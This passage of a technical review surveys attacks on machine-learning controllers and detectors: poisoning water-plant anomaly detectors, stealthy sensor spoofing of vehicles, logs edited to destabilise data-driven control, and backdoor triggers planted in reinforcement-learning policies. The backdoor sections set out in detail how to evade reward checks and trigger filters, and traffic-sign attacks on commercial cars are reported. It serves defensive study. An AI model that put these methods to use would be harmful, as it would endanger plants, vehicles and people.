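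They tested both on seven attacks modelled on recordings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore. Each attack used a false water level to try to make a tank overflow or run empty. The detector examined sequences of 2 to 30 readings.

| Sequence length | Successes, simple method | False recordings needed | Successes, gradient method | False recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
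| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

Longer sequences generally made poisoning harder, because each false reading appears in many overlapping sequences and has to fit all of them. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. The team used thresholds of 0.1 or 0.2 but found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset.

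The number of false recordings matters because the detector has to retrain between them. If a plant retrained weekly, 39 rounds would take about nine months. Kravchik and colleagues note that in that time, ordinary changes in the process may undo the poisoning, or an operator may notice it. They also worked with stored data, so the false readings could not affect the process. In a real plant, the controller would receive the same false water levels and respond to them, so the poisoning could disturb the process and expose the attacker.

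### Training detectors on altered attacks

A defender can also add altered examples to the training data. Erba and colleagues argue that such adversarial training does not suit a detector trained only on normal operation, since the defender has no attack data to alter. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used detectors that learn from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. They altered the recorded attacks on SWaT by repeatedly changing whichever input most affects a classifier's decision. They then trained three types of detector based on decision trees on the resulting 112,480 samples and 410,400 normal ones.

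The paper reports 95 per cent accuracy on real attack data that it describes as not used in training. But the altered samples came from that same attack data, so the test does not show how the detectors would handle a new kind of attack. Accuracy is also a generous measure here, because normal operation makes up 88 per cent of the test data and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right that often.

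### A generated attack on a vehicle

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an attacker that learns to cause physical harm while avoiding detection. In its main experiment, the attacker controls only the sensor that reports a simulated car's sideways position. One neural network, trained on normal driving, predicts this sensor's reading from its past values and the other sensors' readings. A second network adds a displacement to the prediction. Its training rewards a large gap between the reported and true positions and penalises departures from the prediction that would be unusual in normal driving. A third network checks whether the altered reading is still consistent with the other sensors' readings.

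The car was changing lanes at 20 kilometres per hour. The attack moved it up to 2.51 metres off course and kept it outside its permitted corridor for 3.37 seconds. A conventional residual detector raised an alarm in 0.7 per cent of time steps, slightly less often than it did without an attack.

The paper also tested five learned detectors, each set to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two that monitored only the altered signal flagged 0.1 per cent of the attacked readings. The other three compared several signals and flagged between 23 and 28 per cent. Two of those three had been trained on labelled examples of this attack, and the paper stresses that they still missed about three quarters of it. But 25 alarms in 100 readings, instead of the usual one, is a clear warning to a defender, and a monitor that counted alarms over a short period would probably detect the attack.

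In a second closed-loop test, the researchers connected real vehicle network hardware to a real-time truck simulation. The attack made the truck travel up to 7.7 kilometres per hour faster than normal, while the detector's alarm rate stayed at its usual level.

### What learned detectors gain and lose

Conventional detectors, which predict readings from equations, have blind spots as well. The attack by Liu and colleagues, described in the first section, adds a false offset that fits the equations of a power grid exactly. A detector that also models how the plant changes over time is harder to fool, because the false offset c has to change as a real one would:

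c(t+1) = A·c(t)

The matrix A describes how the plant's deviations develop on their own. Suppose a room loses a tenth of any excess warmth per step. A false offset of 1 degree then has to shrink to 0.9, 0.81 and so on, or the detector will flag it. A false offset in a tank's water level can stay constant, since water does not drain away by itself. Only introducing the offset could cause a residual, and the attacker can do this slowly enough to keep the residual within the noise.

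Learned detectors save engineers from writing these equations, and they can pick up relations among dozens of signals that nobody has described. Replaying only part of the data often backfired because it broke these relations. But the detectors learn only what helps during training, which may not include that a working plant's readings never stay completely constant. Attackers can also exploit retraining, which a fixed set of equations does not undergo.

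Defenders can also calculate the blind spots of a linear grid model exactly, so they know which groups of meters would allow a hidden attack and can protect those first. They can search an autoencoder for blind spots, but they can never be sure of having found them all.

### Hiding an attack and causing damage

In the experiments by Erba and colleagues, the attacker sent false readings only to the monitoring system. The controller still received the true ones, and the damage came from separate commands to pumps and valves. Such an attacker needs access to both the commands and the monitoring data, but can choose the false readings purely to avoid detection.

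In the poisoning and vehicle attacks, the controller and the detector receive the same false readings, which must be wrong enough to cause a harmful command but plausible enough to avoid an alarm. The vehicle study shows the conflict between these two requirements by training the attacker with different goals.

| The attacker's training rewards | Largest error (metres) | Time steps with an alarm |
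|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | 0.16 | 0.5% |
| Staying hidden and causing harm | 2.07 | 0.4% |
| Both, plus fitting the honest sensors | 2.51 | 0.7% |
| Causing harm | 500 | 75.5% |

The attacker who only hid did no more harm than ordinary tracking errors. The one who only caused harm produced an absurdly large error and constant alarms. Hidden attacks can still be dangerous because small errors may add up. Let λ be the share of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody corrects it, and c the error that the attacker can add per step without an alarm. The hidden deviation e then follows

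e(t+1) = λ·(e(t) + c)

If c is 1 centimetre and λ is 0.9, the deviation levels off at 9 centimetres. If λ is 1, it reaches a metre after 100 steps and keeps growing. A car's sideways position and the level in a tank behave like this because nothing pulls them back. In plants whose deviations grow by themselves, according to the paper, the false readings needed to hide the attack would soon leave the normal range. The damage a hidden attacker can do therefore depends largely on the plant. A better detector reduces c, which mainly slows the attacker down.

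Physical damage also shows up in sensors that the attacker does not control, and the more damage the attacker does, the more of these readings they have to account for. When a car leaves its lane, for example, its other sensors measure the turn, which is how three of the learned detectors noticed part of the attack.

To stay hidden, attackers also have to keep sending false readings after the damage is done, until the process has recovered. In Erba and Tippenhauer's tests, the detector that follows one sensor's pattern sometimes raised an alarm only after the false readings had stopped, probably because the plant was still in an abnormal state.

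## Corrupting the data from which the controller is learned

If an attacker poisons the data from which a controller is learned, the controller itself does the damage, possibly long after the attacker has left. An attacker who poisons an anomaly detector still has to disturb the process by some other means. The attacker may want a controller that destabilises the plant, one that steadily follows a policy the attacker has chosen, or one with a backdoor, which works normally until it meets a trigger. Operators would probably notice an unstable controller soon after switching it on. They might notice the attacker's policy only from its results, and a backdoor only after someone had used it.

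### One edited log

Suppose an engineer has to control the plant

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

but knows neither the growth factor, 1.2, nor the strength with which commands act, which is 1. The engineer sends test commands, records the deviations that follow and fits both numbers to the log. If b̂ is the estimated strength, the rule

u = −(1.2/b̂)·x

should return the plant to its target in one step. With b̂ = 1 it does.

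Now suppose that an attacker halves every deviation in the log and leaves the commands alone. Dividing the plant's equation by two gives

x(t+1)/2 = 1.2·(x(t)/2) + 0.5·u(t)

so the altered log perfectly fits a plant in which commands are half as strong. The engineer sets u = −2.4x, and the real plant, whose sensors are honest, then follows x(t+1) = −1.2x(t). A deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. Checking how well the model fits the log doesn't reveal the error, because the fit is exact.

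This attack works only against some designs. With the rule above, the real plant stays stable for any estimate between about 0.55 and 6, so overestimating the strength is much safer than underestimating it. A more cautious engineer might use u = −(0.3/b̂)·x, which aims to shrink deviations by only a tenth per step. Halving the estimate would change that rule to u = −0.6x, and the plant would settle faster than intended.

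### An attack on every stabilising design

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, found a way to alter the log that works whichever stabilising rule the engineer prefers. It changes the apparent growth factor instead of the strength of the commands. For the plant above, the false log would fit x(t+1) = (1.2 + δ)x(t) + u(t), where the attacker chooses δ. The engineer then looks for a gain k such that u = −kx appears to stabilise the plant.

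| Shift δ | Growth factor in the log | Gains that appear stable | Real closed-loop factor with those gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | −1 to 1 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |
| −2 | −0.8 | −1.8 to 0.2 | 1 to 3 |

The stable range, −1 to 1, is 2 wide, so a shift of 2 moves the real factors completely out of it. Every gain that looks stable in the log then fails on the plant. With δ = −2, the plant appears from the log to need no control. With a smaller shift, some of the gains that look stable still work, and the outcome depends on which gain the engineer picks.

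The paper proves the same result for linear plants with any number of variables. The target is direct data-driven control, in which a program calculates the controller from recordings without first fitting a model of the plant. One such method, by De Persis and Tesi, arranges the recordings in three matrices: the commands U, the states X₋ and the states one step later X₊. The program looks for a matrix G such that

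X₋G = I and UG = K

where I is the identity matrix and K gives the control rule u = Kx. The product X₊G then describes how the controlled plant changes from one step to the next. If the attacker replaces X₊ with X₊ + δX₋, the program works with X₊G + δI instead. This shifts every eigenvalue by δ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of deviation grows or shrinks per step. The program makes sure that each apparent eigenvalue λ̃ is smaller than 1 in size, so for |δ| ≥ 2 the real eigenvalue λ satisfies

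|λ| = |λ̃ − δ| ≥ |δ| − |λ̃| > 2 − 1 = 1

Every pattern of deviation therefore grows. The attacker does not need to know the plant's equations or the design program, both of which earlier attacks of this kind required.

Changing only X₊ is enough if the log consists of separate pairs of states. In a continuous recording, each "next" state is also the present state of the following pair, so changing only X₊ would make the two copies disagree. Digge and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that turns the true recording into a false one that is consistent throughout with the shifted plant. The algorithm leaves the commands unchanged because the engineer chose them and might notice a difference.

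The guarantee assumes a linear plant, sensors that measure its whole state, and test commands varied enough to reveal how the plant behaves. It also assumes that the engineer trusts the altered log and designs a controller to stabilise the plant that log describes. The attacker has to read and rewrite the entire state log between the experiment and the controller design.

The researchers simulated the attack on a batch reactor with four state variables and two commands, using a recording of 15 steps. With δ = −2, the program returned a controller that appeared stable, but the reactor's real deviations grew exponentially. The attack also worked with measurement noise of up to 0.05, when the test commands ranged from −1 to 1, though stronger noise required a larger shift.

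The required change to the data can be very large. A pattern of deviation that actually halves at each step has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and δ = −2 turns this into −1.5. In the false recording, the pattern alternates in sign and can grow about 440-fold in 15 steps. The reactor's false recording did grow exponentially. The paper calls the attack difficult to detect because the recording is consistent, but it tests no detector and offers no safeguard. An engineer who knew the reactor's normal range would have good reason to doubt such a recording. The paper notes that fitting a model gives engineers a chance to spot inconsistencies, and that direct design skips this step. A short supervised trial of the finished controller should also expose the instability, since the sensor readings are no longer falsified by then.

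### Rewards that teach another policy

A less conspicuous attacker leaves the plant stable and changes what the controller tries to achieve. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, introduced the view of this attack as an optimisation problem. Their learner has a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. It estimates the plant and the reward function from the log, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker may change only the recorded rewards, from r⁰ to r, and solves

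minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ over r, such that the learner's best policy is π†

where π† is the policy the attacker wants. The condition contains the learner's own training problem, as in Kravchik and colleagues' attack on anomaly detectors.

The paper's smallest example has two states. Staying in either state earns a reward of 1, and moving to the other earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. The attacker swaps the recorded rewards, which also swaps the Q-values, so the learner now prefers to keep moving. The paper proves that an attacker can make the learner adopt any policy by changing the recorded rewards, provided that the states and actions are finite in number and the log contains every combination of them.

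The cost depends on how bad the attacker's policy looks to an honest learner. Let Δ be the largest disadvantage of the attacker's action in any state, measured in Q-values, plus a margin that makes the new policy clearly the best. An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change as small as possible then needs a change of between

½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ

In the example, with a margin of 1, Δ is 2 and the limits are 0.1 and 1.9. The swap changes each reward by 1. An attacker who wants a small but lasting error can therefore teach a policy almost as good as the one learned from clean data, with little change to the data.

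The team also attacked an LQR for a simulated vehicle. The learner estimated the vehicle's motion and the cost function from 400 recorded steps. With unaltered data, the learned controller drove the vehicle to position (0, 0), but the attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1). Measured as the square root of summed squares, the necessary changes to the rewards had a size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves, or about 0.6 per cent. In the poisoned control rule, u = Kx + k, the gain K was almost unchanged, but one entry of the constant k rose from about 0 to 1.35. The corresponding gain is also 1.35, so the vehicle settles one unit away from where it should. This controller would pass a stability test, so the operator would have to notice that the vehicle stops in the wrong place.

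This learner takes its rewards from the log, but many others do not. An engineer who writes the cost formula can recalculate every reward from the recorded states and commands, so an altered reward would either have no effect or be easy to spot. The attack is more plausible when the reward is measured separately, such as a laboratory's grade for product quality. The attacker also has to know the whole training log and how the learner uses it.

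### Planting a trigger

A backdoored policy must choose the attacker's target action in every state where the trigger is present, and otherwise earn about as much reward as a clean policy so that nobody looks for a fault. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) assume that the attacker has broken into the computer on which the policy is training. After each practice episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the observations in a small share of the recorded steps and changes the rewards for those steps. The learning algorithm then updates the policy from the altered record.

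Earlier attacks, such as TrojDRL from 2019, made their changes during the episode and recorded fixed rewards, for example +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. These rewards may be too small to make the controller learn the target action. Suppose a vehicle earns one point for every later step in which it keeps driving, and the target action ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving on is worth 99 points.

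| Attack | Value of the target action | Value of driving on | Lowest reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Fixed reward of +1 or −1 | 1 | 98 | −1 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 | −99 |
| Q-Incept | 100 | 99 | 0 |

SleeperNets subtracts the expected future value from the reward when the trigger is present, so that only the choice of action counts. It also corrects the reward of the preceding step to keep the values of ordinary states unchanged. Without this correction, a fixed bonus can make a policy prefer longer routes because they offer more chances to collect the bonus. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under SleeperNets' rewards always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and is also the best policy for the original task, although practical training may not find that policy.

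In six simulated tasks, which included merging onto a motorway and steering a racing car, SleeperNets triggered the target action 100 per cent of the time. The poisoned policies earned on average at least 96.5 per cent as much reward as clean ones. A version of TrojDRL with the same access succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time in the motorway task. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the altered rewards can become very large and stand out, a weakness visible in the table.

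*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes a simple check that flags any reward outside the task's natural range. In the game Q\*bert, honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. The check catches both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacks' influence.

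Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward within the range and changes the recorded actions instead. It looks for steps where the policy's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the observation and records the target action in place of the real one. Training therefore links the target action to good results when the trigger is present, even though the policy took other actions at those steps. The table shows how often each of the three attacks triggered the target action when rewards had to stay within the range, averaged over five training runs.

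| Simulated task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic car among hazards | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

In the motorway task, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100 per cent without the limit and only 1.5 per cent with it. A range check adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to train without one, even though Q-Incept evades it. Q-Incept works because it rewrites the actions. When the researchers left out that step in the network task, its success rate stayed below 5 per cent.

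The motorway task was also the hardest for Q-Incept, which had to alter a tenth of all steps. Rathbun and colleagues suspect this is partly because the task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the policy for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode at once, which makes a dangerous target action harder to learn. They suggest that how designers set up a task could limit backdoors.

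### A printed patch and a real robot

In simulation, the attacker can insert the trigger exactly as it appeared in training. On a real robot, the trigger is a physical object whose appearance changes with the camera angle and the light, while the readings from other sensors depend on whatever is nearby. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor under these conditions on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot's policy used a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels and 36 lidar distances to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but could not alter the lidar readings.

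The team trained the policy in a simulator and then planted the backdoor in further training. They used an image generator to produce many variants of the patch instead of a single fixed one, and the program also varied their size, brightness and contrast and sometimes covered part of them. The attack altered only the 5 per cent of steps at which the outcome differed most from the learner's prediction, because these steps influence the policy most. The target behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight at an obstacle and stopping.

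The table shows results on the real robot for policies trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. BadRL, an earlier attack, also concentrates on influential steps.

| Attack | PPO: reached the goal without the patch | PPO: obeyed the patch | TRPO: reached the goal without the patch | TRPO: obeyed the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
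| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets did worst here, so its perfect record in simulation is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to a real robot. The new attack barely affected ordinary driving. An operator who tested the robot only without the patch would see its success rate fall by two or three percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation between training runs.

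The new attack's success rate on the PPO policy fell from 83.5 per cent to 43.4 per cent with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7 per cent without the changes in size and lighting. The paper attributes the weakness of fixed patches to the changing lidar readings. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the lidar input varied in every test and camera conditions may explain part of the difference. It does show that variety in training makes a physical trigger much more effective.

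The paper describes an attacker who manipulates a small share of the training data and cannot change the reward function, but the attack needs more access than that. The published procedure also includes a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour whenever the patch is visible. Someone who could only edit stored data could not add that step. The extra step also makes the comparison with the older attacks hard to interpret, since those work through altered rewards. The result is better evidence of what a dishonest supplier could build into a robot's policy than of what an intruder could achieve by editing stored data.

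### Who could make these changes

The attacks differ more in the access they require than in their mathematics.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who might have that control |
|---|---|---|
| Destabilising log | All recorded states, between the experiment and the design | Someone with write access to the plant's stored data, or to the connection that carries it |
| Policy poisoning | Recorded rewards, with knowledge of the data and the learner | Whoever measures or stores the rewards |
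| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards during training | An intruder on the training computer, or the company that trains the policy |
| Q-Incept | The same, and the recorded actions | The same |
| Floor patch | The training program, and later the floor in front of the robot | The company that trains the policy, with someone at the site |

An attacker who fully controls the training computer could replace the finished policy with one they had trained themselves, so they don't need to disguise poisoned data. Data poisoning adds most to the threat when an intruder can write to the stored records but not to the program or the finished model. Few of the experiments restrict the attacker in this way. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also read each new episode during training, so editing an old archive once would not be enough.

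An attacker can also corrupt training through the simulator. The 2025 study assumes that the attacker cannot change the simulator's code, but *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) considers a malicious employee who can change both the training environment and the reward function. A company that trains several controllers in one simulator would expose all of them to such a person. Many users also lack the resources to train a policy themselves, so they buy or download one and can't check the data it was trained on.

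### What data checks and backdoor detectors catch

Checks on training data work best when they compare it with something the attacker could not reach. Digge and colleagues' attack leaves the commands unchanged to avoid such a check. Q-Incept changes them, so the altered steps should differ from an independent record of the commands sent. That record must be kept on a separate system, and an intruder who controls both systems can make the records match. In both of their papers, Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training system, which makes the attack harder but doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest supplier.

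A customer can try to remove the trigger from the policy's observations. A method that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022 learns which patterns occur in clean observations and filters out everything else. Against Q-Incept in Q\*bert, it reduced the attack's success rate to 18 per cent while the policy kept a high score. The 2025 paper then tested an attacker who knew about the filter, ran the trigger through the same procedure beforehand, and trained the policy to recognise what was left. No setting of the filter stopped this attack without ruining the policy's normal performance.

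Vyas and colleagues defeated the filter more simply. Their trigger in the game Breakout was a missing tile in a position that the rules never produce. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, so the filter treated this one as normal and left it in place. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the policy had taken.

They therefore looked inside the policy's network. The policy had to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping into lava, and the trigger was a cross of lava squares. Individual units in the network responded clearly differently in episodes with the cross in view than in episodes with the goal in view. The researchers then trained simple detectors on the responses of 64 units, using only episodes without the trigger. At best, the detectors caught 92 per cent of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 3 per cent of clean ones.

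The false alarms matter because triggers are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger, the detector raises about 300 false alarms for each real trigger it might catch. A robot that handed control to a person at every alarm would do so on 3% of trips, which may be acceptable in a warehouse but not on a motorway. The detector must also react before the policy carries out the target action, so counting detected episodes can overstate the protection. The researchers planted their backdoor by a standard method and did not take the detector into account. An attacker who controls the training could train the network to respond to the trigger much as it responds to ordinary scenes, as the attacker in the Q\*bert test did with the filter.

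## What attacks need outside the laboratory and what has been observed

Many of the attackers described so far can already rewrite every reading that reaches a controller, send their own commands to its pumps or edit the data on a training computer. Someone with that much control over a waterworks could do harm without machine learning, by opening a valve. Whether an attacker needs machine learning depends on what they can reach and what they want.

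### What machine learning adds to an attacker's access

An intruder who controls the commands and wants quick damage gains the least from machine learning. In the jamming experiments described earlier, training saved the attacker almost no time against a conventionally controlled pole, because blocking every command worked just as well. Training saved more time against a drone, but the saving matters only if something limits how long the attacker can jam, such as a defender who can locate the transmitter.

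An intruder who wants to stay hidden has a better reason to use machine learning, as Erba and colleagues' live trial at a water testbed showed. But Erba and Tippenhauer fooled most of the detectors they tested by freezing the sensor readings, which requires no learning, so a sensible intruder would try that first. Machine learning becomes more useful when the detector compares many sensors and the intruder controls only some of them.

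The objection is weakest against printed patterns, because the attacker doesn't need to enter a network. Even so, a person at the roadside has simpler options, such as covering a stop sign or putting up a fake speed limit. A printed pattern is worth the effort mainly if people overlook it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*) used an image generator to design posters that a car, but not a person, would read as a traffic sign. When they showed images to 121 people, about 21 per cent thought the posters contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary signs. Only 41 per cent thought the posters looked like something from daily life, so many passers-by might find one odd without knowing what it was for.

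### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Most research on altered traffic signs uses academic detection models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead tested four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States, without identifying the car models. The cars recognise signs with a camera and show them on a display. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, and prepared each attack on two openly available models. This gave six altered signs for each sign-recognition function, and the researchers drove past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

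| Car | Sign | Car still remembered the sign after 60 seconds | Altered signs that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models other than the ones used to design the attacks.

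Those published rates did not predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful signs fooled car 2 in all three runs, although its method had a published rate of only 18.9 per cent. Another method had a published rate of 89.8 per cent and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, yet it failed on all four cars. A product can therefore be more vulnerable to a particular attack than academic models are. The researchers could not establish why, because the cars' software is closed.

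Three runs per sign is a small sample. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time would fail all three runs in about one case in five, although chance is very unlikely to explain all 28 failed combinations. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, whereas the team tested one model from each of four.

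### Why remembering a sign matters

To test the cars' memory, the researchers held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove on. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking, which protected the simulated cars described earlier, typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

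An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that the car drives through m stretches of road, each just long enough to register a sign, and that the attack fools the detector in stretch j with probability fⱼ. If the stretches are independent, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁·f₂·…·fₘ

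P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)·(1 − f₂)·…·(1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 0.5 probability of success in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and creates a false one 97 per cent of the time. A conventional test that averages over camera frames would give 50 per cent for both.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess earlier attacks on the models they were designed for. Allowing for memory reduced the average success rates of three hiding attacks from 57, 87 and 48 per cent to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. One research group had published both a hiding attack and an attack that creates false signs. By the usual measure, the group's hiding attack appeared about three times as effective as its false-sign attack, but with memory included, the hiding attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the false-sign attack 88 per cent.

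Sign memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. Car 1 no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the test, yet none of the attacks worked on it. Car 2 kept signs in memory for a minute and was the only car on which any attack worked.

The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, which kept each sign in view for a long time. Suppose that a car can see a sign from 30 metres, needs one second to register it, and misses it with probability 0.8 in each second. At 5 miles per hour, the car has about 13 chances to register the sign and misses them all 5 per cent of the time. At 35 miles per hour, it has about two chances and misses both 65 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats each second as independent. The pattern and the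 light hardly change from one second to the next, so misses probably cluster, which would make the sign easier to hide than the estimate suggests. The failed attacks on the roof are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary driving than their number implies.

### False signs on two commercial cars

If a car's memory of signs helps attackers who create false ones, such attacks should do better on real cars. Ma and colleagues tested their posters on commercial cars from two leading brands. They drove past each poster ten times while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. A false limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a false "children crossing" sign appeared in 97 per cent of runs. Between runs they drove the car away until the sign had cleared from its memory, so that they would not count one success twice.

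This result agrees with the prediction but is not an independent replication, because two of the researchers had also worked on the study of four cars. The experiment also measured only what the display showed, not what the car did. A driver would probably ignore a displayed limit of 5 kilometres per hour on a motorway, but a system that adjusts the speed automatically might not.

The team used a simulator to test the effect on a car's movement. The car braked for the false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for three posters made with earlier methods. The main reason was that the detector recognised the new design from farther away, which gave the car more time to react. In outdoor tests, it recognised the new design from up to 30 metres, but one earlier design from only about 15 metres.

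### From a misread sign to a wrong movement

In the 2023 simulations described earlier, cars always stopped at altered stop signs even though the most effective attack had an average success rate of 71 per cent. Tracking explains part of this gap, but the average is also misleading. Wang and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine ranges of distance, weighted equally. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector missed ordinary stop signs as consistently as altered ones, so the attack made no difference. Within 20 metres, the average success rate was about 35 per cent.

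An attacker can close much of the gap by designing the attack for the whole vehicle. Modelling how large the sign looks at each point in the approach raised the rate of violations by about 20 percentage points on average. Concentrating on the distances at which the car could still stop raised it by about 28 points, and doing both raised it by about 70. In another test, at 35 miles per hour with six combinations of tracking and braking settings, the redesigned attack made the car pass the stop line in 98 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for the original. Unlike the attackers of the four commercial cars, these attackers knew the detector.

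In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, a separate team (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in steering. They ran three complete driving programs from a public competition, unchanged, in the CARLA simulator. Their attacker knew the network that processes the camera images but not the rest of the program, and could place one patterned patch in the scene. Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three programs.

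Patches designed to steer a vehicle out of its lane failed on the two driving programs for which the researchers report detailed results. The patches changed the driving direction the networks produced, but the steering commands hardly changed. Both programs compare this direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in one program, the vehicle left its lane. In the other program, the vehicle stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because of the conventional controller that turns a planned path into steering commands. For one of the programs, the GPS rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

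Nothing in the programs overruled a false reason to stop, and an unexpected stop in moving traffic can also cause a crash. The attacker knew nothing about the GPS rule. An attacker who knew about it might keep the false direction just within the rule's tolerance. Wong and colleagues recommend studying attackers who know these other parts of the program. The three programs date from 2021 and 2022, and the tests covered two locations in one town.

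Intermittent attacks can affect driving. In *AD²*, false signals in only some of the camera frames significantly worsened the driving of end-to-end networks in simulation.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Some tests use only photographs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. The photographs show that the bars can cause classification errors at close range, but a car travelling at 35 mph covers 4.58 metres in 0.3 seconds and would normally have to recognise the sign much earlier.

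Lighting also affects how well attacks work. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign fooled a detector in 85 per cent of frames in sunshine, 75 per cent under cloud and 48 per cent at night, while their false speed limit stayed above 96 per cent throughout. In Wong and colleagues' simulations, a patch designed without allowing for colour and lighting did not stop the vehicle. The team then turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be on a real road.

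Real systems also contain equipment that many experiments omit. Suppose a water tank has a mechanical float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water reaches 2.8 metres. A false digital reading can make the controller keep pumping, but the tank will not overflow unless the switch fails or the attacker disables it. Experiments on stored plant data cannot show whether such a device, or an operator who hears an unusual noise, would stop the attack in time. An attacker also may not know which version of the software a product runs, and an update can remove a weakness or introduce one.

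Laboratory tests can also miss dangers. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers, only 79 of which deal specifically with autonomous systems. It argues that the connections between components expose weaknesses that tests of still images or of perception alone rarely reveal. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* concludes that researchers need closed-loop tests on real hardware.

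### Demonstrations and malicious use

Researchers have attacked commercial cars for years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using printed signs that consistently misled a car in real driving conditions. In that study and the two later ones on commercial cars, the researchers made the signs themselves. Their results show what an attacker could do to a product, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it with intent to harm.

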